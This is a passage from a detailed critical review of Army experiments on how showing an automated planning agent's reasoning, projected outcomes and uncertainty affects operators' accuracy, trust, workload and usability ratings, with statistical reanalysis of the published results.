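The drawback of the design is that participants learn as they go. Someone who starts with the full display may discover that most missions depend on speed, sensor coverage and the weather, and can use that knowledge when she later gets the plain display. By then she also knows that the agent makes mistakes. This carry-over would raise scores for the plain display and make the differences between the three displays smaller than if each participant had used only one. If it affected the accuracy results, it probably made the benefit of transparency look too small.

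### The three displays

The plain display named the play and its target in a short phrase, such as "A1 sector search on friendly boat" (quoted by Bhaskara). It showed no reason for preferring Plan A to Plan B.

The reasoning display added a text box about the factors that influenced the recommendation: the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, the environment, and how well each vehicle suited the job. A pie chart, which Bhaskara calls a sprocket, showed these factors as wedges of different sizes and colours. The vehicle icons on the map also showed some of the vehicles' characteristics.

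The full display marked the agent's uncertainty in all three places. A wedge of the pie chart and a vehicle's icon on the map became see-through, and a bullet point in the text described the uncertainty, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". A participant using the reasoning display might learn that the agent had chosen Hawk, the fast aircraft, for its speed, while the full display would also show her that Hawk might be slower than usual that day.

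Since the text, the icons and the chart changed together, the experiment tested only their combined effect. Participants might have done just as well with the text alone, or the pie chart might have accounted for most of the improvement.

### More good plans accepted, more bad ones rejected

Participants made better choices with each addition. The table's rates of proper use and correct rejection come from Bhaskara's review, which lists the plain display's rates as 11 and 12 points lower, respectively, than the reasoning display's. The other columns are estimates, calculated by applying the formulas for overall accuracy and signal detection to these average rates.

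| Display | Proper use | Correct rejection | Overall accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (Level 1) | 76% | 55% | 68% | 0.83 | −0.29 |
| Reasoning (Levels 1 and 2) | 87% | 67% | 80% | 1.57 | −0.34 |
| Full (Levels 1, 2 and 3) | 89% | 81% | 86% | 2.10 | −0.17 |

With the plain display, participants scored only slightly above the 62.5 per cent they would have got by always accepting Plan A. They overruled about one in four good recommendations and noticed only a little more than half of the agent's mistakes.

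Adding the agent's reasoning reduced both kinds of mistake. The improvements in proper use and correct rejection were statistically significant, and disuse, the rejection of good plans, fell from 24 to 13 per cent. This is roughly what one would expect if people reject good plans because they don't understand the reasons for them.

Adding Level 3 information mostly helped participants catch the agent's errors. Correct rejection rose by another 14 points, which was also significant, while proper use rose by a non-significant two points. Bhaskara concludes that the reasons alone were enough to improve proper use and that the uncertainty information led participants to question the agent when it was wrong. The first conclusion is sound, but it doesn't mean that Level 3 information is useless for recognising good plans. Participants were already accepting 87 per cent of good plans without it,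 which left little room for improvement, and the experiment could easily have missed a small gain.

Participants were better at telling good recommendations from bad ones with the full display. Their d′, which measures this ability, was about two and a half times as high as with the plain display. The threshold c also moved towards caution, but only a little. Participants didn't reject more good plans, which they would have done if the uncertainty markers had simply made them warier.

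Overall accuracy also suggests that d′ rose. If it had stayed at 0.83, no change in participants' willingness to accept plans could have raised their accuracy above about 69 per cent, but they reached 86 per cent. This calculation assumes the bell-shaped curves of signal detection theory and uses group averages, but the gap is wide enough that a more careful calculation is unlikely to change the conclusion.

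The gains look smaller when counted in missions. Each participant saw three wrong recommendations per display and caught an average of about 1.7 with the plain display, 2.0 with the reasoning display and 2.4 with the full one.

It's less clear whether participants improved because they followed the agent's reasoning or because the extra text reminded them of the messages. A display that added a plain reminder, such as "check the weather and the commander's orders", would help separate these explanations. If the reminder worked as well as the agent's reasons, designers could get the same benefit with much less effort.

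### No measured cost in time or workload

The time participants took to choose between the plans did not differ significantly between displays, and neither did their workload ratings on the NASA-TLX. The team also tracked participants' eyes, since people tend to look at things differently when they are working harder. Those measures showed no differences, according to *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022).

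Mercado and colleagues conclude that the results support the benefits of transparency "without additional costs". They contrast this with earlier research, in which better performance came with slower decisions and more work. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes one example, a 2014 experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which people identified targets with the help of an automated classifier. Information about the sensors' accuracy and the uncertainty of the results helped them classify more targets correctly, but they took longer and reported a higher workload.

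The conclusion goes further than the evidence. A non-significant difference means that chance could fairly easily have produced a gap as large as the one observed if the displays took equally long, not that they did take equally long. A real slowdown can fail to reach significance because it is small, people's times vary a lot from mission to mission, or too few people took part.

How large a slowdown could have escaped notice? In a within-subjects comparison of two displays, the smallest average difference that a researcher can expect to find is approximately

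d = (1.96 + z(power)) / √n.

Here n is the number of participants, and power is the chance of getting a significant result if the difference is real. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. The result, d, is the average change from one display to the other divided by the standard deviation of that change across participants. A d of 0.5 means the average change is half as large as the typical variation in how much people change.

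*Adaptable Automation Transparency* provides a benchmark from later Australian experiments on a similar vehicle-choice task. Before recruiting, its researchers calculated that they needed 73 participants for a 95 per cent chance of detecting a d of 0.43 in accuracy, which they describe as a small to medium effect. The table applies the same reasoning to response time, with a slight correction for small samples. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the change in people's times has a standard deviation of ten seconds.

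| Participants | d detectable with 95% power | d detectable with 80% power | The same in seconds (80% power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 5.3 |
| 60 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| 73 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 3.3 |

If the full display really slowed people by three seconds, an experiment with 30 participants would find a significant difference only about a third of the time. Even with 60 participants, the chance would be less than two in three. An experiment that can detect a rise in correct rejections from 55 to 81 per cent can still miss a few seconds of extra reading.

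A slowdown of that size might not matter much. Operators in the Air Force's test of the full IMPACT station called about 24 plays an hour, so an extra five seconds on each would add up to two minutes. They would also make about four fewer wrong choices in that hour if the laboratory's error rates held, though the rates probably wouldn't hold, because an agent fit for a real base would be wrong less often. Five seconds could matter more in a single urgent decision, since a boat travelling at 30 knots covers about 77 metres in that time.

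To show that a display does not slow its users by an important amount, a researcher can decide beforehand how much delay would be acceptable and then check whether the entire confidence interval, the range of slowdowns compatible with the data, lies below that limit. With a limit of five seconds, an interval from one second faster to three seconds slower would support the claim well. If the interval ran from two seconds faster to nine seconds slower, the difference would still be non-significant, but the researcher could not rule out an unacceptable delay.

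The null results for workload deserve more weight than this statistical argument alone would justify. The questionnaire and eye-tracking results agreed, and the two measures have different weaknesses, since people can misjudge their own effort but have less control over their eye movements. Van de Merwe and colleagues also found no change in workload in any of the experiments they reviewed in which people responded to an agent's proposals. If transparency greatly increased workload in this kind of task, an experiment should have detected it by now. However, they warn that some of the samples were small, and several insensitive experiments could all miss the same small increase.

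In other kinds of task, greater transparency has sometimes come with signs of higher workload. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment in which the NASA-TLX scores of people supervising a robot in a maze rose with transparency, mainly on the physical demand scale. The experimenters thought participants might have counted the extra reading as physical work. In another experiment, people monitoring a robotic squad member took longer looks at its display when it showed more information.

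The extra information may also have added almost no net burden in the plan-choice task. Chen and colleagues had suggested that a display could make up for some of the extra reading by sparing the operator some thinking. The results are compatible with that idea, but equally compatible with a small added burden that the experiment could not detect. Response time did rise significantly when the Army researchers repeated the task with a different display.

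Participants rated the reasoning and full displays as more usable than the plain one, with no significant difference between the first two.

### Did participants trust the agent too much?

The trust questionnaire covered the agent's analysis of information and its suggestions separately, and the results differed. Trust in its analysis did not change significantly from one display to another. Trust in its suggestions was higher with the full display than with the plain one, while the reasoning display fell somewhere between and did not differ significantly from either. (Bhaskara's closing summary has the full display beating the reasoning display on trust, but her detailed account of the results does not support this.)

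Mercado and colleagues had expected no change in trust in the agent's analysis, because the information on the screen was always accurate. But participants using the plain display saw hardly any analysis to judge, so it would have been just as reasonable to predict that their trust would rise once they could see how good the analysis was.

The trust comparison also had little statistical power. The team analysed only the ratings collected after the first block, when each participant had used one display, so it compared different people rather than the same people across displays. This avoided carry-over but gave up the main advantage of the within-subjects design. With 20 people per display, such a comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of psychology. It could easily have missed a moderate rise in trust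 in the agent's analysis.

The rise in trust in the agent's suggestions is the more awkward finding, because the agent was equally reliable with every display. If people trust an adviser more because it explains itself, even though its advice is no better, they seem to have been persuaded without good reason. Chen and colleagues had not expected transparency by itself to raise trust.

Participants' choices are the best evidence against the idea that the explanations made them rely too heavily on the agent. They accepted 45 per cent of the agent's wrong recommendations with the plain display and only 19 per cent with the full one. Over-reliance should have raised that figure. With the full display, participants chose better when to follow the agent, but they followed it about as often overall. They accepted about 64 per cent of all recommendations with the plain display, 67 per cent with the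 reasoning display and 63 per cent with the full display.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes trust as "best calibrated" with the full display, meaning that participants complied when the agent was right and rejected its advice when it was wrong. Calibrated trust in this sense restates the accuracy result and adds no evidence about participants' attitude towards the agent. The experiment supports the claim that people relied on the agent more appropriately, but the trust ratings cannot show whether their opinion of it became more realistic.

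The researchers could have checked the calibration of participants' trust directly by asking after each block how many of the eight recommendations had been right and comparing the answers with the true figure of five. They could also have asked for a confidence rating before each choice. A participant with well-calibrated trust would be less confident in the missions where the agent was wrong, even if her general opinion of it was high.

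Participants might also reasonably have a higher general opinion of an agent that shows its reasoning. Such an agent is more useful than one that is wrong equally often but doesn't explain itself, because the operator can spot its mistakes. Participants with the full display ended up with the right plan 86 per cent of the time, and they may have given the agent some of the credit. The questionnaire's item on deceptiveness may also have raised the scores, since an agent that shows its uncertainty about the fog deserves a better score for honesty even if its plans are no better. Participants may therefore have trusted the agent more because it was more candid or useful, rather than because they mistakenly believed it had become more reliable.

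Higher trust is not always harmless. In the first of Wright and colleagues' convoy experiments, the groups that saw no reasons, or that saw the ambiguous age of the report, reported more trust in the agent and accepted more of its bad advice. Trust and good judgement rose together in Mercado and colleagues' experiment but moved in opposite directions in Wright's, so a designer could not tell a helpful display from a harmful one by trust scores alone.

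### Projection and uncertainty arrived together

The experiment followed the 2014 SAT model in treating projected outcomes and uncertainty as a single level, so each display showed either both or neither. The 14-point gain in correct rejection could therefore have come from the projections, the uncertainty information, or the combination.

Published descriptions of the full display differ in emphasis. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* says that the display added projection information, "including uncertainty". Bhaskara describes only the uncertainty and attributes the improvement to it. Her examples, the see-through wedge and icon and the line about fog, suggest that uncertainty was at least the more prominent addition. The line about fog warns that an estimate of speed may be wrong, but doesn't tell the participant when Hawk will arrive.

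Either kind of information might help a participant catch a mistake. If the screen shows a prediction that boat 4 will take eleven minutes, and the commander has just asked for a response within five, the participant can see that the plan is too slow. If the screen shows a warning that the arrival time depends on the weather, she has a reason to recall the latest weather report.

Projected outcomes are easier for a designer to provide than uncertainty. A route planner like IMPACT's already calculates travel times and fuel use, so displaying projected outcomes takes little more than screen space. To display uncertainty, the software must also estimate how far its own calculations might be off. In the Army task, the researchers simulated the agent and could decide which information it treated as uncertain. A real agent that had not received the commander's latest message might not detect that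 anything was missing, and would then have no uncertainty to display.

Separating the two effects requires a display that includes projections but leaves out uncertainty. Stowers and colleagues built one for the next experiment.

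## The second experiment: separating uncertainty from projection (Stowers and colleagues, 2016 to 2020)

Stowers and colleagues kept the choice between Plan A and Plan B but compared three new displays. The reasoning display showed the agent's plan and its reasons (Levels 1 and 2). The projection display added the results the agent expected from each plan (Level 3). The uncertainty display included all of this and marked what the agent was unsure about, which the researchers labelled U. Comparing the projection and uncertainty displays would isolate the effect of uncertainty information.

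The new experiment had no plain Level 1 display, so it could not test the earlier finding that people choose better when they see the agent's reasons.

### A new screen

Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019), in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, describe two faults in the first experiment's screen. The pie charts for the two plans sat one above the other, so participants had to look back and forth to compare them feature by feature. Participants also hardly used the map, which wasted a lot of space.

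The redesigned screen put more information on the maps and moved the rest into two panels below them. One panel had sliding scales, which the team adapted from an Air Force design, and the other was a text box. The table combines the descriptions by Cha and colleagues and by Bhaskara.

| Part of the screen | Reasoning display | Added on the projection display | Added on the uncertainty display |
|---|---|---|---|
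| Two maps, one for each plan | Vehicles and routes, with larger icons for faster vehicles | A marker on each vehicle showing how long it will take to reach its goal | Faded icons for vehicles whose abilities or timing are uncertain |
| Four scales: time, coverage, fuel and capability | The agent's priorities, with the most important scale on the left and the widest | Two circles on each scale, one for each plan, with a higher circle for a better result | Hollow circles where the agent is unsure of the result |
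| Text box | The reasons for each plan | The results the agent expects | What the agent is unsure about and what it has assumed, in yellow |

In the earlier example, the agent recommends sending Hawk and Panther to find a man quickly because it lacks the information that the commander now wants the whole area searched. On the reasoning display, the operator would see that the time scale was the widest and read that Hawk is the fastest aircraft. On the projection display, she would also see Plan A's circle above Plan B's on the time scale and below it on the coverage scale. On the uncertainty display, Plan A's circle for time might be hollow, next to a yellow line stating the agent's assumption that the search will be short.

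The circles show projections and also put the two plans side by side. An operator who remembers that the commander wants coverage can choose the plan with the higher circle on the coverage scale without reading any text. If people choose better with the projection display than with the reasoning display, the reason could be either the forecasts or the ease of comparing the plans.

The screen showed uncertainty without probabilities. Cha and colleagues give some reasons for this choice in their review of display research. In an experiment by Finger and Bisantz, for example, people had to decide whether an icon represented something hostile or friendly. They did better when the icon was only degraded to show uncertainty than when it also came with a probability. Cha and colleagues add that marking a result as uncertain is especially useful when the display can also give the cause, such as the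 unknown condition of the road near the east gate.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, evaluated the new screen with flash testing (people see a screen briefly, then report what they noticed), a focus group, and an experiment. Participants performed better and relied more on key parts of the interface when it showed uncertainty, but they seemed to find it less usable.

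### More correct choices overall

In the main experiment, 53 students each completed 24 missions of about two minutes, in three blocks of eight with a different display in each block. As before, the agent recommended the wrong plan in three of the eight missions in each block. The students made 424 choices with each display, 159 of them after a wrong recommendation.

The number of correct choices rose significantly as the display showed more, F(2,104) = 10.31, ηp² = .17. The F value compares the differences between the displays with the variation left after allowing for some people being better at the task than others. If the displays made no difference, an F at least this large would occur less than once in ten thousand experiments. The partial eta squared (ηp²) means that the choice of display accounts for about 17 per cent of the variation that does not come from stable differences between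 people, which psychologists would usually call a large effect.

An F test on three displays shows only that they did not all produce the same result. In the team's follow-up comparisons, participants did significantly better with the uncertainty display than with the reasoning display. In one early account, members of the team reported that participants also did better with the projection display than with the reasoning display, but not significantly better with the uncertainty display than with the projection display.

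The abstract of the 2020 article describes the displays differently. It lists basic information, then reasoning, then uncertainty, and does not mention projection. Taken literally, this would mean that the lowest display gave no reasons, and much of the improvement might come from adding them. The abstract is probably a simplification, because *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, Cha and colleagues, and the team's earliest reports all give the reasoning display as the starting point.

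### Did people catch more of the agent's mistakes?

The research group consistently reported that participants made more correct choices, but its accounts differ on which choices improved. Members of the team first reported that proper use and correct rejection were both significantly higher with the uncertainty display than with the reasoning display. Army researchers wrote in 2017 that the gain was most evident in correct rejections and that proper use followed the same trend. But a 2018 NATO paper from the group reports a separate test for each rate, and only the effect on proper use is significant. The abstract of the 2020 article reports better "performance and trust calibration", which could describe either result.

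It matters which account is right, because a higher total does not necessarily mean that people caught more mistakes. The table uses invented numbers to show two ways an operator might get an extra half a mission right in every eight.

| Invented case | Proper use | Correct rejection | Correct choices out of 8 | Bad plans approved per 100 wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning display | 80% | 60% | 5.8 | 40 |
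| New display helps her accept good plans | 90% | 60% | 6.3 | 40 |
| New display helps her reject bad plans | 80% | 77% | 6.3 | 23 |

The operator has become better at telling good plans from bad ones in both cases, and her d′ rises by almost the same amount. In one case, however, she still sends the wrong vehicles just as often when the agent makes a mistake. The display is still useful in that case because she saves the time she used to lose by overruling good plans, but a commander who bought it to guard against the agent's errors would not get that protection.

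The accounts may conflict because chance affects the correct rejection rate more than the proper use rate, since each participant saw five right recommendations per display and only three wrong ones. Suppose people accept 85 per cent of right recommendations and reject 70 per cent of wrong ones. If the only noise came from the small number of missions, an experiment with 53 participants would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of about 9 percentage points in proper use, or about 14 in correct rejection. People also differ in how much a display helps them, which makes both gains harder to detect.

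Correct rejection could therefore have risen more than proper use without the increase being statistically significant. This would reconcile the 2017 description of the averages with the NATO paper's tests. It wouldn't explain why the team first reported both increases as significant, but that report compared two displays, and a test across all three can produce a different result.

The safest conclusion is that the fuller displays improved people's choices overall and probably helped them accept good plans. The second experiment does not firmly establish that people caught more errors with these displays, and the first experiment is still the best evidence that they did.

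### What the uncertainty information added

Participants scored highest with the uncertainty display, and members of the team recommended that similar decision aids show uncertainty. But scores were at most slightly higher than with the projection display, which is the relevant comparison.

Researchers need to compare the projection and uncertainty displays directly to claim that adding uncertainty information made the difference. Suppose people chose correctly 70 per cent of the time with the reasoning display, 76 per cent with the projection display and 78 per cent with the uncertainty display. The 8-point difference between reasoning and uncertainty might be significant while the 6-point difference between reasoning and projection just missed significance. This could be mistaken for evidence that uncertainty made the difference, even though it added only two points.

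The experiment doesn't show that uncertainty information is useless. With 53 participants, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of roughly 0.4 standard deviations between two displays. It could have missed a smaller benefit, especially one that occurred only in some of the missions.

There is some reason to expect that. The agent could be wrong because either the commander's priorities or the facts had changed. When the commander wants coverage instead of speed, the operator can find the better plan by looking at the coverage scale, and a hollow circle gives her little extra help. But suppose a patrol reports that floodwater has closed the road Panther was going to use. The agent hasn't received the report, so Panther's circle for time remains high and the projection display is misleading. A yellow line explaining that the agent has no information about the road's condition, and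 has assumed it is open, would direct her to the patrol's report. Analyzing the two kinds of mission separately would test uncertainty information better than averaging them.

The example also shows that U conveys the agent's assumptions as well as its doubt. One line that Bhaskara quotes, "The agent assumes that the man will be found quickly", is a premise of the agent's plan and could just as well belong to Level 2, which covers reasoning. If the yellow text did help, the operator might have benefited from learning the assumption rather than that the agent was unsure. A display with the assumptions but no hollow circles or faded icons could separate these effects.

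Another Army experiment separated uncertainty from projection in the same way. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of a small robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Each participant used four displays, of which the second added the robot's reasons, the third its predictions and the fourth its uncertainty. The experimenters paused the simulation to ask what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, adding the robot's predictions to a display that already included its reasons helped participants understand those reasons and predict the robot's future. Adding uncertainty brought no further benefit.

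The robot experiment is useful supporting evidence because it measured understanding directly, which the plan-choice experiments did not. But participants monitored the robot and did not have to accept or reject its plans. Knowing that a prediction is doubtful may be more valuable to someone who has to decide whether to act on it. A later Australian experiment on choosing vehicles, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, also found no gain in accuracy from showing the agent's confidence.

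Cha and colleagues call better performance with the uncertainty display the main finding of the second experiment, but they point out that the visual design had also improved. For instance, the hollow circles were level with the yellow text that explained them, so operators could easily look from one to the other. They also describe uncertainty information as having had a minimal effect on performance in the first experiment. This is hard to reconcile with that experiment's gain in correct rejection, unless the projections produced the gain.

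### Slower decisions

Participants took significantly longer to choose with the uncertainty display than with the reasoning display. The difference was a few seconds in a mission of about two minutes, which Stowers and colleagues call a small loss of efficiency. The research group usually attributes the difference to the time people needed to read and process the extra information.

This seems likely, but it doesn't explain why the first experiment found no significant slowdown. The change of screen might explain the difference. In the first experiment, the uncertainty information took up very little space. In the second, participants with the uncertainty display had two maps with extra markings, four scales with up to eight circles, and a text box with separate statements about reasons, expected results and uncertainty. They also had to look away from the maps to read most of this information.

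All three displays in the second experiment used the new layout, so the layout alone cannot explain the difference between them, but it could have affected how long each addition took to read. Twenty extra words in a box below the map may take longer to find and connect with the right vehicle than a symbol on the vehicle. The first experiment may also have missed a real delay of the same size. To find out whether the layout was responsible, researchers would have to test the old and new screens with the same missions and information.

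The delay itself might have improved accuracy. People often make better decisions when they take longer, and a crowded screen might slow them down enough to remember the commander's last message. The content of the yellow text would then matter less than the pause it caused. Researchers could test this by making everyone wait ten seconds before choosing, whichever display they had. If the reasoning display then produced the same accuracy as the uncertainty display, much of the benefit would have come from the extra time. Researchers could also impose a short deadline. If the uncertainty display lost its advantage under that deadline, it would be a poor choice for an operator who had to decide quickly, such as when a boat was approaching the pier.

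Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the displays (F = .86). If this test had the same degrees of freedom as the one for correct choices, differences at least this large would appear in about 43 per cent of experiments in which the display had no effect. The display would then account for less than 2 per cent of the remaining variation in the ratings, compared with 17 per cent for accuracy. The experiment could have missed a small increase in workload, but participants clearly did not find the fuller displays exhausting.

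The response times and workload ratings are compatible, because a participant may spend five more seconds reading without finding the task harder, particularly if the text saves her from working something out. The NASA-TLX includes a scale for time pressure, but nobody was hurrying her. The same five seconds might well have felt like a burden if several missions had been waiting.

### Trust and usability

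The team improved its analysis of trust by following how each participant's trust developed over the three blocks and adjusting the results for that person's implicit attitude to technology. In the first experiment, the team had compared ratings from different people after a single block.

An implicit attitude is a quick, automatic liking or dislike that a person may not report on a questionnaire or even notice. Psychologists often estimate it with a sorting task. Someone who sorts words faster when machines share a response key with pleasant words than when they share one with unpleasant words presumably has a favourable attitude to machines. A student who already likes machines may rate the agent higher than another student who saw it make the same mistakes. Without an adjustment, the ratings would partly measure attitudes the students held before the experiment.

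The adjustment probably matters less in this experiment than it would have in the first. Each participant rated the agent with all three displays, so a general fondness for machines would raise all of that person's ratings and largely cancel out when the researchers compared them. The adjustment would matter more if people with different attitudes reacted differently to the displays. For example, a participant who dislikes machines might take a hollow circle as an admission of incompetence, while another might appreciate the honesty.

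The choice of display significantly affected trust in both the agent's analysis and its suggestions. Participants trusted its analysis most with the uncertainty display and its suggestions most with the projection display. Summarising this experiment and the robot experiment in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) say that trust increased with transparency "only to a degree" and did not rise further when the display added uncertainty.

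This pattern is fairly sensible because the agent's analysis was more dependable than its advice. A participant who saw exactly what the agent assumed could reasonably think more highly of its analysis and be more careful about its advice.

Participants may also have trusted the agent less because they disliked the crowded screen. Usability ratings followed the same pattern as trust in the agent's suggestions. Both were highest with the projection display and lower once it showed uncertainty. The team noted the similarity and saw it as further support for the idea that usability affects trust. If usability does affect trust, a tidier display of the same uncertainty might have raised trust again, even though the agent would have been no more reliable.

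The uncertainty display had the lowest usability rating of the three, below even the reasoning display. Bhaskara complained in 2017 that the early report gave no statistics to show whether the differences were significant. Members of the team have since stated that display type had a significant effect on usability, but this overall result does not show which pairs of displays differed. The low rating also differs from what the first experiment found, where participants rated the display with uncertainty more usable than the plain one. However, the plain display gave no reasons, so it was easier to improve on than the reasoning display in the second experiment.

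Participants thus gave their lowest usability rating to the display that helped them choose most accurately. A designer who relied on usability ratings would have removed the uncertainty information. That might not have been a serious mistake, since the information seems to have improved accuracy only slightly over the projection display, but the ratings alone could not justify removing it.

The ratings also don't show which feature people disliked, because the faded icons, hollow circles and yellow text all appeared together and the team did not analyse them separately. Members of the team suggested that graphics might be easier to use and quicker to read than text. Participants may have disliked only the yellow text, in which case the circles and icons could stay.

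### Levels 1 and 3 without Level 2

Neither experiment tested a display that showed the proposed plan and its expected results without the agent's reasons. Each fuller display added information to the previous one, so every display that included Level 3 also included Level 2. The second experiment used its extra display only to separate uncertainty from projection. The robot experiment had four displays but added the levels in the same order.

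The SAT model's prediction that a hurried operator could do without Level 2 therefore remained untested. The table shows which combinations of reasoning and projection the two plan-choice experiments covered.

| | No reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **No projection** | Level 1: first experiment | Levels 1 and 2: both experiments |
| **Projection** | Levels 1 and 3: untested | Levels 1, 2 and 3: second experiment; in the first, only together with uncertainty |

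An experiment with all four combinations could show whether reasons still help once people can see the expected results. If participants did as well with Levels 1 and 3 as with all three levels, Level 2 would be unnecessary for that task. If they did much worse without Level 2, much of the projections' value would depend on the reasons.

The slower responses in the second experiment are another reason to test the missing display, which would leave out the agent's reasons. Operators who did not have to read those reasons might respond somewhat faster and still make the same choices. At eight missions per display, adding a fourth display would increase each participant's total from 24 missions to 32, which is longer but not impractical.

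The redesigned screen would need only a few changes. The scales would all have the same width and be in random order, so they would no longer reveal the agent's priorities. The maps would show arrival times but draw every vehicle at the same size, and the text box would contain only expected results. An operator could still infer some of the agent's reasoning. If Plan A's circle is higher for time and lower for everything else, she can guess that the agent recommended it for its speed. Levels 2 and 3 are therefore harder to separate on a real screen than in the SAT model.

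Such a display would probably work well when the commander's priorities had changed, since the operator could compare the plans on whatever now mattered most. It would be less useful when the agent had relied on an outdated fact. If the agent sends boat 4 around the salvaged wreck, the projection will show the boat arriving late, but the operator would need to know the reason for the detour to see that the delay is unnecessary.

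## The third experiment: an agent that criticises or compliments the operator's choice (2017 to 2018)

In the first two Army experiments, the agent proposed a plan and the participant judged it. Wohleber, Stowers and colleagues (2017) partly reversed these roles in *Effects Of Agent Transparency And Communication Framing On Human-Agent Teaming*. The participant chose a plan, the situation changed, and the agent commented on the choice. Depending on the participant's group, the agent either criticised the plan by naming a requirement it failed to meet or complimented it by naming one it met. The researchers call this difference "framing" and wanted to know whether it changes the effect of transparency.

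In its 2015 report on autonomy, the Air Force favoured software that critiques a human's plan over software that proposes its own, because a critique comes too late to bias the human's first idea. Wohleber and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence of how people react to comments on their choices, but it can't show whether the Air Force was right, because every participant received comments.

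Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019) write in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, an Army report, that an operator and an agent working together on a real base would need to exchange such comments all the time. In their example, the agent sends a ground robot to watch a bridge, but the robot falls behind schedule just as watching the bridge becomes more urgent. The operator can tell the agent to give more weight to timeliness and then look at its revised plan, or she can suggest sending an aircraft instead and let the agent work out the consequences. The third experiment tested a small part of the second option, in which the agent assesses the operator's idea.

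### One mission, two possible comments

In another invented example, the participant has to find a man near the base road, and the commander wants a quick response. She chooses Plan A, which sends the fast aircraft Hawk and the ground vehicle Panther. She then receives a message that the commander now suspects several men are hiding along the road and wants the vehicles to search all of it. The critical agent comments that Plan A does not meet the coverage requirement, while the complimentary agent comments that it meets the speed requirement. The participant has to decide whether she agrees.

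Each participant used two of the displays from the second experiment, in random missions where the agent was again right five times out of eight.

The reasoning display covered Levels 1 and 2, and the uncertainty display added Level 3 and U. Framing varied between groups, so each participant worked with either a critical agent or a complimentary one. The two displays and two framings formed a 2×2 design.

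The display affects how much the participant can check. With the reasoning display, the critical comment may be her only direct sign that Plan A would search too little of the road. With the uncertainty display, she also sees Plan A's circle below Plan B's on the coverage scale. Since projections and uncertainty appeared together, the experiment can't show which mattered.

Both comments in the example are true, which complicates the comparison between the groups. The agents differ in the facts they give as well as in tone, and the critical agent's fact is usually more useful. Suppose a plan has to meet four requirements (time, coverage, fuel and capability) and has an 85 per cent chance of meeting each, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all four is about 52 per cent. Learning that it meets one of them raises that chance to 61 per cent, while learning that it fails one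 lowers it to zero. In a choice between two plans, the better one may still fail a requirement, so a criticism doesn't prove that the participant should switch.

### More agreement, but no measurable change in performance

Task performance did not differ significantly between the displays or between the framings. The experiment did not reproduce the gain in correct choices that Stowers and colleagues had found between the same two displays.

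The third experiment's failure to repeat the accuracy gain is only limited evidence against it, because the analysis included about 26 people, roughly half as many as in the second experiment. The published F value from the second experiment implies that the fuller display improved accuracy by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations of the change. With 26 people, an effect of that size would reach significance roughly 70 to 85 per cent of the time, so the third experiment had a real chance of missing it. The task had also changed, and participants who have already committed to a plan may use the extra information differently from those who are still choosing.

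Participants agreed with the critical agent more often when it was less transparent, but their agreement with the complimentary agent stayed about the same regardless of transparency.

One explanation is that people defer to criticism they can't check. A participant who is told that her plan fails on coverage, without a projection to compare it with, may assume that the agent knows something she doesn't. With the fuller display, she can check for herself and will sometimes conclude that the criticism is wrong or unimportant. She has little reason to check a compliment, because accepting it doesn't require her to change her plan. This would favour transparency, since an operator should be able to resist bad criticism, but the performance results don't confirm that participants resisted the right comments.

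The agreement rate can't settle this either. Suppose that agreeing is the correct response when the agent is right and an error when it is wrong. If H and F now stand for the proportions of right and wrong comments that a participant agrees with, her accuracy follows the same formula as before, and

agreement = (5/8) × H + (3/8) × F.

The table shows three ways in which agreement could rise by 12 percentage points. The numbers are invented.

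| Invented case | H | F | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.40 | 65% | 72.5% |
| She agrees more with everything | 0.92 | 0.52 | 77% | 75.5% |
| She agrees more only when the agent is right | 0.99 | 0.40 | 77% | 84.5% |
| She agrees more only when the agent is wrong | 0.80 | 0.72 | 77% | 60.5% |

The same rise in agreement could accompany much better choices, much worse choices or almost no change in accuracy. If participants simply became more deferential, accuracy would change by only a quarter as much as agreement, and an experiment of this size would almost certainly fail to detect a three-point shift. This explanation fits the published results best, though a mixture of much better and much worse choices would also fit them.

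### Does criticism earn trust?

The abstract of the 2017 paper states that critical framing improved participants' perception of the agent and their trust in it, regardless of the level of transparency. The research group's 2018 NATO paper reports the effect of framing on trust only as a trend (p = .057). A p-value of .057 is barely weaker evidence than one at the usual threshold of .05, but neither is strong enough to justify the abstract's unqualified claim.

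The framing comparison also had the least statistical power, because each participant worked with only one of the two agents. With 13 people in each group, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 1.15 standard deviations, which is very large. A result near the significance threshold in a study this small probably overestimates the effect.

The NATO paper also describes other results with p-values below .10 as trends, but these are weak evidence. A 2×2 design allows three tests of each measure, for the effects of the display, the framing and their interaction. With six measures (performance, agreement, two trust scales, usefulness and reliance), that makes 18 possible tests. If nothing had any effect, nearly two of the 18 would still give p-values below .10 on average.

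The sample figures in the NATO paper also do not match the degrees of freedom of its tests. With 26 people in two groups, each test should have 24 degrees of freedom for error. Such a mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as researchers excluding some participants from one analysis or someone miscopying a figure into a later summary. The original conference paper is the better authority on the sample. The calculations here are approximate because they assume 26 people in equal groups.

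Criticism could still plausibly raise trust. An agent that always praises the operator's choice may seem to be flattering them, particularly if it praises a plan's speed when the commander now wants coverage. An agent that criticises at least seems to be checking the plan. Wohleber and colleagues also found signs that framing matters most when transparency is low, possibly because participants with little other information on the screen judge the agent mainly by its comments.

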